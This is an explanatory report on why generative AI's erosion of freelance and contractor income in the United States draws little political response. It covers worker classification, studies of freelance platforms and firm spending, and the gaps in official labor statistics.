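# Why AI job losses among freelancers and contractors draw little political response

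## What makes a job loss dispersed, and who are the freelancers and contractors?

Generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request, came into wide use from 2022. Freelancers such as copyeditors, proofreaders and graphic designers, who sell their services one project at a time, were among the first people to lose paid work to it. Governments have so far done little about these losses. One explanation is that politicians tend to act on concentrated losses, such as the closing of a large factory, whereas these losses are dispersed, meaning that they fall on many people in many places, a little at a time. This explanation sounds plausible, but the word "dispersed" combines several claims, and freelancers have a different legal position from most people with jobs.

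### Who has an employer

American law divides people who work for pay into employees and the self-employed. Most ordinary worker protections, such as the minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance, come with being an employee. The law treats independent contractors as businesses and the people who pay them as clients, not employers.

The line between employees and contractors is not always clear. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours, a worker's status depends on "economic reality", meaning whether the worker runs a business or depends economically on someone else for work. The Department of Labor (2026) announced a new rule in November, effective January 22, 2027, that gives most weight to who controls the work and whether the worker can make a profit or a loss through initiative or investment. Actual practice counts for more than the wording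 of a contract, so a business cannot turn an employee into a contractor just by using that word in an agreement.

But the rule does not change tax law or state law. Except in a long list of exempt occupations, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the business can show that it does not control the worker, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an established trade of their own. So the same person can be a contractor under one law and an employee under another. Some businesses also misclassify workers, by mistake or deliberately. In its proposal for the rule, the Department of Labor cites a review of state audits by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, in which 10 to 30 percent of employers had done so.

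A freelancer works alone and sells that work project by project. Nearly all freelancers are independent contractors, but many contractors, such as roofers, would not call themselves freelancers. A platform worker finds customers through an app or website, such as Uber or Upwork. (Upwork is an online labor market where clients post projects and freelancers bid for them.) Platform workers do not all have the same legal status, but in the United States these companies generally treat them as contractors, in which case neither the platform nor the client is their employer.

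Unlike freelancers, agency workers have an employer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Technical Note* defines temporary help agency workers as people paid by the agency, and contract-firm workers as employees of a firm that hires out its staff, usually to one customer and at that customer's premises. Suppose a publisher uses two proofreaders, one from a staffing agency and one freelance, and replaces both with software. The agency must find its proofreader another assignment or let them go, while the freelancer loses a client without being laid off by anyone.

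### How many there are

According to *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, a column from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, the United States had an estimated 16.5 million self-employed workers in 2025, about one in ten workers. Official data are consistent with this estimate. Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2025 show about 9.8 million unincorporated self-employed workers, including 680,000 in farming. FRED's *Employment Level* (2026), a data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes, shows another 6.9 million who worked through their own corporations in December.

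Those 16.5 million include shopkeepers, restaurant owners and farmers. For contractors alone, officials mostly use the figure of 11.9 million, or 7.4 percent of workers, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024). The summary covers July 2023 and also counts 945,000 temporary agency workers and 862,000 contract-firm workers.

Other estimates of the contractor share run from 3.3 to 15 percent. Much of the difference comes from the period each estimate covers. The official interviewers ask about a single week, and the 11.9 million are people whose main job that week was contracting. Another 1.9 million did it as a second job. The Department of Labor's estimate is 24.8 million because it starts from tax research in which contracting was the main source of income for only 48 percent of the people who did any. Someone who edits two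 manuscripts a year will appear in tax records but probably not in a survey about one week in July.

The wording of survey questions also affects the count. When Abraham, Hershbein and colleagues, in *The Independent Contractor Workforce*, asked people who had described themselves as employees a follow-up question about contract work, the share of workers counted as contractors nearly doubled, to about 15 percent. They explain in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, that contractors often speak of "working for" a client, so the interviewer records them as employees. *Business Owners and the Self-Employed* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, gives a figure of 33 million in its title, using data on the owners of businesses that have no employees.

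These totals include many people whose work AI cannot do. In July 2023, arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations had the highest share of contractors, at 28.1 percent. About 3.5 million Americans work in these occupations, so if that share has held, roughly a million of them are contractors. Construction has more contractors, perhaps 1.3 million, but a chatbot cannot do physical work such as hanging drywall. Freelance programmers and bookkeepers are also exposed to AI, but the number of people exposed is still smaller than 16.5 million.

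In the official survey, about 80 percent of contractors said they preferred their arrangement, and only 8 percent would rather have had a traditional job. So freelancers who want help with lost income do not necessarily want to become employees, and a politician who offers them only employee status may find that few want it.

### How a freelancer loses work

Clients rarely dismiss freelancers, because freelancers seldom have an ongoing job with them. A project ends when the freelancer delivers it. She loses income when the next project does not come, or comes with fewer hours or at a lower rate.

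Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that in the months after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in text-heavy services such as copyediting won about 2 percent fewer new contracts a month than expected, judging by less exposed freelancers, and their monthly earnings on the site fell by about 5 percent. Since earnings fell by more than contracts did, the average contract must have paid about 3 percent less. None of these figures is a count of people who lost their jobs. A copyeditor in that position still has clients and has work in most weeks, so she would truthfully tell a survey interviewer that she is working.

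Employers adjust more slowly than freelancers' clients do, because a salaried job combines many tasks, current software may do only some of them, and the employment contract is rigid. When employers do cut a job, the loss tends to be a distinct event, with a letter and a last day.

### Five ways to concentrate a loss

Suppose a plant closes and 1,000 workers each lose a job that paid $50,000 a year, while 20,000 freelancers scattered across the 50 states each earn $2,500 a year less than before. Each group loses $50 million a year. The $2,500 figure is realistic, since it is about 5 percent of what a full-time contractor earns. Median earnings for full-time contractors were $949 a week in the July 2023 survey, or about $49,000 a year.

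Two job losses with the same total can differ in almost every other way. A loss can be concentrated by person (how much each one loses), by place (whether they live near each other), by employer (how many businesses made the decision), by time (how quickly it happened) and by cause (whether people can attribute it to one thing).

| Measure | The plant | The freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss in a year | $50 million | $50 million |
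| Person | $50,000 each, the whole wage | $2,500 each, 5 percent of a $50,000 income |
| Place | One town and its surroundings | 50 states, with 400 people and $1 million in the average state |
| Employer | One | Perhaps 28,600 pairings of freelancer and client |
| Time | One closing date | About $48 a week, all year |
| Cause | One decision, which the owner can be pressed to explain | A slow season, a cheaper rival, a client's budget or AI |

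The number of pairings is based on 2016 tax data that the Department of Labor uses, which show that the average contractor received 1.43 payment forms from clients that year. This is only a rough guide, since a busy freelancer on a website may have dozens of clients. If the freelancers were spread evenly over the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, each district would have 46 of them. The member whose district contains the plant may represent 1,000 people who are out of work, as well as their families and the shops where they used to spend their wages.

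Equal total losses do not mean equal harm. Someone who loses a whole wage may lose their house, while most of the twenty people who each lose $2,500 will keep theirs. A government that does more for the plant workers may be responding to greater need, so the extra help does not by itself show that it neglected the freelancers. But the plant workers' losses stay that high only until they find other jobs, while a fall in freelance rates could last.

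An average loss of 5 percent could result from every freelancer losing a twentieth of her income, or from one in twenty losing everything and the rest losing nothing. In the second case, the loss would be as concentrated by person as a plant closing, but still dispersed in the other four respects. The Brookings averages alone don't show which case is closer to the truth, though losses were larger among freelancers with stronger records, so they were not uniform.

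Real job losses are often concentrated on some of the five measures and dispersed on others. If a national retailer shuts two stores in every state on the same morning, the loss is concentrated by employer and time but dispersed by place. The same is true if a single publisher drops 500 freelance illustrators by email, and if the email mentions AI, the loss is also concentrated by cause. Mixed cases like these can show which kind of concentration matters to governments. Comparing the plant with the 20,000 freelancers cannot show this, because the two differ on every measure.

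### From a loss to a law

Several things have to happen before a loss of income leads to a law. Somebody has to record the loss. Workers, voters or statisticians have to attribute it to a cause, in this case AI. The people who lost income, or others acting for them, have to organize and demand help. Legislators or officials have to find a program that can pay, or create one. The order can vary, since a legislature may act on a forecast before there are any losses to record, but a group is unlikely to receive money if any of these steps fails.

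For the plant, each step is fairly easy. US law requires larger employers to give advance notice, known as a WARN notice, of a plant closing or mass layoff, and the workers' claims for unemployment insurance create a second record. Reporters will ask the owner for a reason. The workers know each other, may have a union, and have a mayor with strong reason to speak for them. Unemployment insurance already exists, and in 1962 Congress also created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave training and income support to workers whom officials certified as having lost their jobs to trade.

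No one files a notice when a client stops hiring a freelancer. Each freelancer sees only her own loss of work and can't readily tell whether AI caused it. She has never met most other freelancers and may be bidding against them. Employers' payroll taxes pay for unemployment insurance, so the program usually excludes people who have no employer.

That last obstacle can be overcome. Congress temporarily opened unemployment insurance to self-employed workers during the pandemic in 2020, as Equitable Growth recounts. Those workers lived across the country and had no common employer, but they lost work at the same time and the cause was clear. One episode from such an exceptional period proves little, but it suggests that workers spread across places and employers can still draw a political response when their losses are simultaneous and have an obvious cause.

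The claim to be tested is that freelancers' losses to AI draw little political response because freelancers are dispersed, which makes them fail at several of these steps. If this is right, a loss of the same total size at one plant should draw more of a response, and freelancers should do better when their losses are sudden or when it is obvious who caused them.

Two other explanations would make dispersal irrelevant. One is that the losses may be too small to matter. If each of the million or so contractors in arts and media lost $2,500 a year, the total would be $2.5 billion, equal to fifty of the plants in the example. That is a lot of money, but it may not be noticeable in an economy with 163 million workers. If this explanation is right, a modest concentrated loss would also draw little response, and the response to freelancers' losses would grow as the losses did, even if they stayed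 dispersed.

Alternatively, governments may rarely respond to any job loss beyond paying the benefits that existing law provides. People remember the factory closings that prompted a president to visit and forget the many that drew no such attention. If most factory workers also get little help, there is little real difference between how governments treat them and how they treat freelancers, and even very large job losses from AI might not lead to new legislation.

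## Has AI reduced freelance work so far?

Most of what economists know about AI and freelancers comes from online labor markets, especially Upwork, because a fall in demand shows up there almost at once. Ramp Economics Lab, the research arm of a payments company, points out in its letter *AI's First Substitution* that a company can cut back on freelancers without paying severance or following an HR process. Freelance work also comes in separate pieces, such as a blog post or a logo, so a client can give one piece to a chatbot without reorganizing anything else. These websites also record who did which job, when and for how much, while nobody keeps such a record for freelancers who find their clients by word of mouth.

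OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and hardly anyone had planned for its success, so researchers could compare demand for freelancers before and after that date. But demand also changes with the season and the economy. Researchers usually correct for this with difference-in-differences, according to the survey *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). They take the change in demand for an occupation in which AI can do much of the work and subtract the change over the same months for an occupation in which it can do very little. If writers' jobs fall by 10 percent while video editors' jobs fall by 4 percent, the method attributes the extra 6 percentage points to AI. This is correct only if demand for both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI, and much of the disagreement among the studies is about whether it would have.

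### The first findings

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. For writers, editors and proofreaders, jobs per month fell by about 2 percent and earnings by 5 percent relative to freelancers in less exposed occupations. These results are the source of the Brookings figures. Freelancers in design and art had similar losses, 2.1 and 5.2 percent, after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in the spring and summer of 2022. Because the two declines affected different people at different times, the link to AI is less likely to be a coincidence.

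The figures for writers probably understate the losses. Most freelancers on the site start no new job in a typical month, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists used a substitute formula that accepts zeros. When there are many zeros, its results can't be read as percentages. Other results in the same paper allow a better estimate. A writer's chance of getting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level, and writers who did get work got 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these declines imply roughly 14 percent fewer jobs. Income per working writer fell by 5.1 percent, though with a wide margin of error, so total earnings may have fallen by about 15 percent. A loss of $2,500 on an income of $50,000 is therefore at the low end. Pay per job hardly changed, although the two headline figures suggest a cut of 3 percent.

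Good freelancers did no better than others. Hui and colleagues measured quality in six ways, including past earnings, hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and found no sign that any of them protected a freelancer. The best freelancers may even have lost more than the rest. Most of the estimates point that way, but many are not statistically significant, and they call this evidence only "suggestive". Hui put it more firmly in an INFORMS press release, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, saying that high-quality freelancers "are losing out more than anyone else". One possible reason is that the best freelancers charge more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared. Another is that weaker freelancers gain more from using AI themselves.

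The study covers only the first five months of ChatGPT. It includes only freelancers whose profiles were visible in April 2023, so it omits anyone who had already closed their account. It also omits work outside Upwork, and a writer who lost a job on Upwork may have found one elsewhere.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted job posts on a leading freelance website. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs prone to automation fell by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. Both figures appear in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, each remaining post for automatable work drew 8.57 percent more applications than before.

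The two studies' results are much closer when the falls compared are 21 and 14 percent, rather than 21 and 2. The studies also measure different things. Posts show what clients want to buy, including jobs they never fill. If some writers leave the site, those who stay share the remaining work among fewer people, so each loses less than the market as a whole. Some writers probably did leave, because the total number of applications must have fallen by around 14 percent, given a fifth fewer posts and about 9 percent more applications for each.

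### Translators and web developers

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2026) found an occupation that gained work, which neither of these early studies did. On a large, unnamed freelance website, translators lost work after ChatGPT's release while web developers gained it. The detailed estimates are in an earlier version, *AI and Jobs* (2023), which covers May 2022 to October 2023. The comparison group is freelancers in construction design, each matched with a translator or web developer of similar experience, prices and ratings.

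They repeated the calculation in two other ways, once allowing each market its own trend over time and once using a weighted mix of construction designers as the comparison group.

| Method | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Web developers' jobs | Web developers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched freelancers | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
| With separate time trends | −6.2% | −24.2% | +4.3% | +46.5% |
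| Weighted comparison group | −5.4% | −15.5% | +3.9% | +23.1% |

The direction of the effects never changes, but their size does, and the earnings figures deserve little trust. They come from logarithms of monthly earnings that are mostly zero, so the analysis must have added some constant first, which makes the results depend on the units. Measuring earnings in cents instead of dollars would have made both the estimated losses and the estimated gains larger.

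To explain why the same software hurt one group and helped the other, Qiao and colleagues built a model of competition among freelancers. There are *n* of them, all selling the same service. AI can do a share *a* of the tasks involved, so a job that would cost a freelancer *c* in time and effort costs only (1 − *a*)*c*. Clients pay a price *p* = *S*(*a*) − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total amount of work that freelancers sell. *S*(*a*) stands for the size of the market, and it shrinks as AI improves, because more clients do the job themselves. When each freelancer chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given, each ends up selling

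*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] / [*b*(*n* + 1)].

A small improvement in AI therefore saves the freelancer an amount proportional to *c*, but it also shrinks the market at the rate |*S*′(*a*)|. As long as the saving is the larger effect, freelancers sell more and earn more. In the model, clients leave slowly at first and then faster, so the two effects are equal at a single "inflection point", beyond which freelancers sell less and earn less. Suppose *S*(*a*) = 100 − 80*a*² and *c* = 40. Each freelancer's sales are then proportional to 60 without AI, 65 when AI does a quarter of the tasks, 60 again when it does half, and 20 when it does everything. On this view, ChatGPT had already passed the inflection point in translation but not in web development.

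The release of GPT-4, a stronger AI model, in March 2023 provided a test of the inflection-point model, which predicts that a market can go from gains to losses as AI improves, but never back. None of the 13 markets went from losses to gains, but this is limited support because only three had losses before GPT-4. The markets that supposedly passed their inflection point with GPT-4, such as contract law and financial planning, had losses after its release that are at best barely distinguishable from zero.

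The comparison group, construction design, is also a problem. Photography had the largest gain in jobs, about 24 percent, though ChatGPT could not take photographs in 2023. It seems far more likely that construction design was shrinking for unrelated reasons, which would make every other market look better. If photographers had been the comparison group, web developers would have appeared to lose about 14 percent of their jobs instead of gaining 6 percent (a rough figure, since the matched samples differ), and translators would have appeared to lose about a quarter. The gains in web development may therefore depend on the choice of comparison group, while the losses in translation appear with either one.

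That would also bring the study closer to the others. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found falling demand for automatable coding. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes a study of Upwork by Liu and colleagues (2023) that found the same. But according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), Upwork's data show freelancers with substantial coding work earning 11 percent more for the same jobs than in November 2022. Clients may well be buying less of the simple code while paying more to programmers who can handle complicated projects.

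One result in the preprint avoids most of these problems. The researchers counted the jobs that clients filled each week in markets where they could see every transaction. Filled jobs in professional and business writing fell by about 24 percent relative to construction design. There are no individual zeros to distort this figure, and the true loss is larger if construction design was also shrinking.

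### Price and skill

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang 2026) examines 2.26 million contracts won by 49,610 Upwork freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. It scores each occupation by the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up by at least half, rather than sorting occupations into exposed and unexposed. Photography scores close to zero and translation scores highest. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed occupations fell by 7.0 percent relative to unexposed ones, and by 9.6 percent in the last year of the data. The gap widened over time, so the early losses were not a brief shock from which the market recovered. These figures too probably understate the decline, because more than half of the quarterly counts are zeros.

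To separate price from skill, Siddiq and Zhang first fitted a statistical model for each quarter that predicts how many contracts freelancers win from how they describe themselves, their credentials, their reputation on the site and their hourly rate. They then ran the model with all sixteen combinations of these four factors to work out how far each one moves the prediction up or down, a contribution economists call a Shapley value. Finally, they compared how the contributions changed in more and less exposed occupations.

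In the most exposed occupations, the combined contribution of the three kinds of skill information fell by 7.8 percent, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. The balance has shifted toward price, but this doesn't show that price now counts for more than skill. Part of the drop in skill's contribution also follows from the fall in demand. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so when demand falls by 7 percent, they have to fall by about as much in total. But that didn't require the contribution of price to rise while those of all three kinds of skill information fell.

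Siddiq and Zhang also found demand moving toward cheaper freelancers, which suggests that clients were not giving price more weight because they had begun to take a high rate as a sign of quality. In the most exposed occupations, demand for the more expensive half of freelancers fell relative to the cheaper half by an extra 3.2 percent over the whole period, which could be chance, and by 7.9 percent in the last year, which is unlikely to be. The advantage of freelancers with strong profiles over those with weak ones shrank by 6.2 percent over the whole period and by 10.3 percent in the last year. Siddiq and Zhang's explanation is that AI narrows the difference between strong and weak freelancers' work, so clients see less reason to pay for experience. If so, good reputations that may have taken freelancers years to build are losing part of their value.

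Siddiq and Zhang saw the profiles only as they stood in March 2026. The data omit freelancers who had closed their accounts by then, and if those freelancers had lost the most, the true losses are larger. The hourly rates also date from March 2026, so a freelancer who had cut her rate after losing work is classed as low-priced for the whole period. Siddiq and Zhang report that rates are fairly stable, which makes this less of a problem.

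### What firms spend

None of these studies can show what a client did after it stopped hiring. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, tried to find out using payment records from Ramp, where he works. Thousands of businesses use Ramp's corporate cards and bill-payment service, and he could see what each of them paid to seven online labor markets and to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic from 2021 to 2025. He kept only firms that had bought freelance work through those markets in both of the first two quarters of 2022.

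From the last quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' total spending that went to online labor markets fell from 0.66 percent to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to AI companies rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the spring of 2022 bought none in the spring of 2025.

The freelance websites' share of spending probably fell partly because other spending grew, since Stevens says the lasting decline in the amount spent on them began only in the third quarter of 2024. The AI companies' share rose by more than five times as many percentage points as the websites' share fell, so most of the AI spending must have had some purpose other than replacing freelancers from those websites.

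Stevens then tested whether the firms that had relied most on freelancers moved furthest toward AI. He sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to online labor markets in the second quarter of 2022, and compared each group with the least reliant one. By the third quarter of 2025, the most reliant firms had cut that share by 15 percentage points more than the least reliant firms, and had raised the share they spent on AI by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the most reliant firms added $0.03 of AI spending for each dollar they cut from freelancers, and that the next group added $0.30. He thinks the true figure is between the two.

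The calculation is a little loose. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and the paper's claim that AI was 20 to 25 times cheaper fits $0.04 or $0.05, whereas $0.03 would make it 33 times cheaper. The calculation also makes AI look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out the wages of employees who now write the prompts and check the results, as well as AI from Google, Microsoft and Meta, which Ramp cannot easily separate from those companies' other products.

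A more serious doubt is whether AI caused the cuts. Stevens reports that the most reliant firms were spending significantly more on the websites in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so their spending was already falling before ChatGPT was released. He answers that the later drop was much larger and lasted. That is a fair point, but it does not address how he chose the firms.

Suppose a small company hires freelancers to rebuild its website in the spring of 2022, making it one of the firms most reliant on freelancers at that time. Three years later the website is finished and the company spends nothing on freelancers. A sample of firms that were buying freelance work in the spring of 2022 will contain many companies like this one and none that began buying in 2023. The sample's spending on freelancers would fall even without ChatGPT, and it would fall most among the heaviest buyers,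 which is the pattern Stevens found. To judge how much of the fall is unusual, we would need to know how many firms that bought freelance work in an earlier year, such as 2016, had stopped three years later, but Stevens's data begin in 2021.

The end of freelance projects would not explain why the same firms spent more on AI. But young technology companies probably use many freelancers and also adopt paid AI tools early, so they could produce that pattern without replacing freelancers with AI.

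Ramp's figures also exclude freelancers whom firms pay directly. If a firm finds a designer on Upwork and later pays her invoices by bank transfer, the study counts her as a cut. One reader replied to the Ramp Economics Lab letter that most companies they knew had hired more contractors over the previous two years, usually for continuing work, because of pressure to keep staff numbers low. This is only an anecdote, but the study doesn't contradict it. The study gives good evidence that many firms left the freelance websites while adopting AI, but it doesn't establish that three cents of AI now does a dollar's worth of freelance work.

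### The companies' own figures

The companies that run the market and sell the software describe a different trend. In an Upwork (2026) survey of 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers, published in July 2026, 38 percent were freelancing, up from 28 percent a year earlier. The survey excluded anyone who was at or below the administrative level or earned less than a minimum amount, so it probably missed many of the freelancers who had lost the most. The number of freelancers can also rise while the work available to each falls. Some people start freelancing because they have lost a job, and if more freelancers share the same projects, each of them earns less.

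Upwork's records of actual contracts are better evidence of growth. In generative AI and creative production, new contracts rose by 90 percent in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13 percent, so clients spent about 65 percent more on this kind of work. Freelancers who used AI for more complex work earned 45 percent more than a year before. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) also attributes some of the growth in demand for jobs that involve generative AI to ChatGPT's release.

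In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint report, *Work at the Frontier*, whose summary emphasizes larger budgets and longer hours for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures. Fixed budgets were about 52 percent larger for AI-related posts than for other posts in the same line of work and month. Hourly contracts involved about 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days, but hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher.

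A comparison of this kind covers only jobs that clients still post. When a client gives a small job to ChatGPT, the job disappears from the data, so the average budget can rise while the total amount of work falls. Small jobs do seem to be disappearing. Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's article on freelance websites' data, *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026).

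Upwork earns money when people use its website, and OpenAI sells AI software, so both would like AI to be good for freelancers. This does not make their figures false, but they may have chosen to publish the comparisons that favor AI. Upwork has been gloomier with its investors. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that the company cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million. Upwork said it was assuming "a heightened pace of AI-related automation". It had little to gain by inventing such news, and its shares fell by about 20 percent. Changes to Google's search engine also contributed by sending Upwork fewer new clients.

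### Gross losses, net losses and who bears them

The gross loss is the work that clients would have bought without AI but no longer buy. For writing, three separate calculations, one of which also includes coding, range from about 14 to 24 percent of the jobs on these websites within a year of ChatGPT's release. Translation lost work too, but how much is less certain. The loss has probably grown since then. Huxiu cites counts by Vollna, a firm that tracks Upwork posts, in which writing posts fell by 32 percent in 2025, IT and networking posts by 27 percent and translation posts by 20 percent. These counts have no comparison group, so a weak economy could explain part of the fall. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) makes this point about exposed occupations in general.

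The net loss is the gross loss minus the new work that AI creates, and the evidence on it is much thinner. Difference-in-differences cannot measure it, because the method only compares groups of freelancers, such as writers and video editors. If AI raised or lowered total demand for freelancers, both groups could move together and the change would cancel out. Upwork's revenue is a crude substitute. It was about $689 million in 2023, according to the company filing that Hui and colleagues cite, so even the reduced forecast for 2026 is 6 to 9 percent higher, before inflation. Freelancers' income may have done worse, because revenue also depends on Upwork's fees and acquisitions. But revenue has not collapsed, and on this evidence the net loss is well below the gross loss in writing and could be close to zero.

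Copyeditors benefit little from the new work, which goes mostly to other people, such as programmers who build chatbots. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a study by Teutloff and colleagues (2025) in which demand rose for skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning but fell for beginners in the same fields. In Vollna's counts, entry-level posts on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for all posts. Experience does not necessarily protect freelancers in shrinking fields, since Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the market than newer ones. The people losing work are therefore beginners in many fields and established freelancers in a few, and they may not see themselves as one group.

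Most of them also lose small amounts. The average freelancer in Hui and colleagues' sample earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so a loss of 15 percent is $30 a month. Upwork must be extra income for most freelancers, though a minority make a living from it.

Many of these freelancers live outside the United States. Makhana Mornings notes that freelancers in India and the Philippines do the most business on Upwork after those in the United States. The 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* rely on the same AI tools that their foreign clients can use instead of hiring them. When an American firm stops buying from a writer in Dhaka, the loss is fully counted in studies of these websites, but the writer is not a constituent of any American politician.

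Freelancers who find clients in other ways probably face the same pressure, but less of it. A translator who does one-off documents for strangers is in much the same position on or off Upwork. A contractor who has edited one company's reports for ten years is harder to replace with a chatbot, because she knows what the company wants and does many small tasks that were never in a job post. Hui and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to ordinary jobs, and the same caution applies to long-standing contractors. For the 11.9 million Americans who contract as their main job, these studies are a reasonable guide to which kinds of work are shrinking, but not to how much income has been lost.

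## What do official labor statistics miss?

Economists study freelance websites partly because government statistics contain so little about freelancers' incomes. A hypothetical graphic designer can show where the gaps are. She is an unincorporated American freelancer with no employees. In 2025 she earned $950 a week, about the median for a full-time contractor, from 40 hours of paid work. In January 2026 her clients began making their simpler graphics with AI, and since then she has earned $475 a week from 15 hours.

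One freelancer now earns about $32 an hour instead of $24 because she lost her quick, low-paying jobs first. Anyone who looked only at her hourly pay would conclude she was doing well.

Beech (2026) reviews the federal sources on jobs and pay in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, an issue brief for Equitable Growth. She concludes that these sources cannot yet show whether AI is changing the labor market. Most of them contain no information about the designer.

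| Source | Whom it leaves out | When the figures appear | What it contains about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | People outside its sample | The next month | Employed, 15 hours, if she is in the sample |
| Payroll survey | Anyone not on an employer's payroll | The next month | Nothing |
| Job openings and separations survey | Anyone not on an employer's payroll | About five weeks after the month ends | Nothing |
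| Unemployment insurance claims | Anyone who does not file, including nearly all the self-employed | The next week | Nothing |
| WARN notices | Contractors, and employees in small firms or small layoffs | Usually 60 days before the layoff | Nothing |
| Census counts of businesses without employees | Businesses with employees | More than two years after the year ends | One business, as before, with half the receipts |
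| Tax records | Income that nobody reports | One to two years later | Her income for the year, but not her hours |

### The monthly surveys

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, in which Census Bureau interviewers ask a sample of households each month about work in a single week. Anyone who did at least an hour of paid work that week counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have had no job that week and have looked for one in the previous month. A freelance designer who has lost most of her work to AI but still did an hour of paid work that week therefore counts as employed, just as she did before.

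If all of the million or so contractors in arts and media lost all their work and started looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would rise noticeably, by about 0.6 percentage points, but it would not change if they each lost half their work.

The interviewers also ask about hours. If the designer says she wants full-time work but business is slow, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts her among people who work part time "for economic reasons". Its broadest measure of underemployment includes this group along with the unemployed. No other monthly statistic comes as close to recording her loss. But the group also includes waiters and cashiers who can't get enough shifts, and the interviewers don't ask anyone in it about AI.

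The survey collects less information about her income. The official weekly earnings figures exclude the self-employed. A supplement each spring asks about income for the whole previous year, so the halving of her income in 2026 could affect figures published in the fall of 2027. Another supplement, every other January, asks people whether they have lost a job in the past three years. She would answer no, because her income fell without her losing a job.

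The survey also reaches few freelancers. It expects to interview about 48,000 of the country's more than 130 million households, so each one represents about 2,750. The sample would include about 360 of the million contractors in arts and media. If a tenth of those 360 had lost half their work, that would be 36 people, too few to support a conclusion about designers or any other single occupation. The sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61 percent since then, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics says falling response rates have made the results even less reliable.

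*The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release for October, reported unemployment of 4.1 percent and 165,000 more jobs on payrolls. The payroll figure comes from a separate survey of employers, who report how many employees they paid. Once a year the Bureau corrects it against the tax records that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance. Those records leave out a freelance designer because her clients pay no such tax on her. If she takes a part-time job in a shop to make up for lost income, payroll employment will rise by one.

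The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey collects data from roughly 16,000 workplaces on how many positions they are trying to fill and how many employees they have hired or lost. It does not count a project posted on Upwork as an opening, or record a separation when a client stops hiring a freelancer.

### The records that a layoff creates

If the designer had been an employee of a design studio when her hours fell from 40 to 15, she could have claimed partial unemployment benefits in most states, and her claim would have appeared in the next week's total. As a contractor, she has nothing to claim. The count is incomplete even for employees. Beech cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that in some years most unemployed people did not apply for benefits.

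The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 applies only to businesses with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. They must usually give 60 days' notice before closing a site or unit where at least 50 people will lose their jobs. For other layoffs, they must give notice if the cuts at one site will affect at least 500 people, or at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the employees there.

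Under this law, a cut of more than half in a worker's hours that lasts six months also counts as a job loss. The designer's hours fell by 62 percent. A company with 150 full-time employees at one site would have had to warn the workers, the state and the local government before making the same cut to 50 of them, but her clients didn't have to notify anyone.

The layoff notices do not go to the federal government, so it has no national count of them, and Beech adds that they leave out remote workers. But each notice lists an employer, a place and a date, so researchers can compare layoffs with later election results. They have no equivalent list for freelancers.

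### Census counts and tax records

In May 2025, the Census Bureau (2025) reported that 29.8 million businesses had no paid employees in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. If a freelance designer loses income in 2026 but stays in business, the count for that year will still include her business, as the 2025 count did, and her loss will slightly reduce total receipts for her industry and area. If a studio lays off another designer who then starts freelancing, the count will rise by one while the first designer's income falls.

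The data behind *Business Owners and the Self-Employed* are more useful because they follow the owners of these businesses over time and record moves between self-employment and wage jobs. They could show whether designers are giving up their businesses, though not why.

Tax returns come closest to a full record of her loss. Her return lists her receipts, her expenses and a code for her line of work. But she will not file her 2026 return until spring 2027. Beech says tax data take about one to two years to become ready for research, so economists may not see her loss until 2028.

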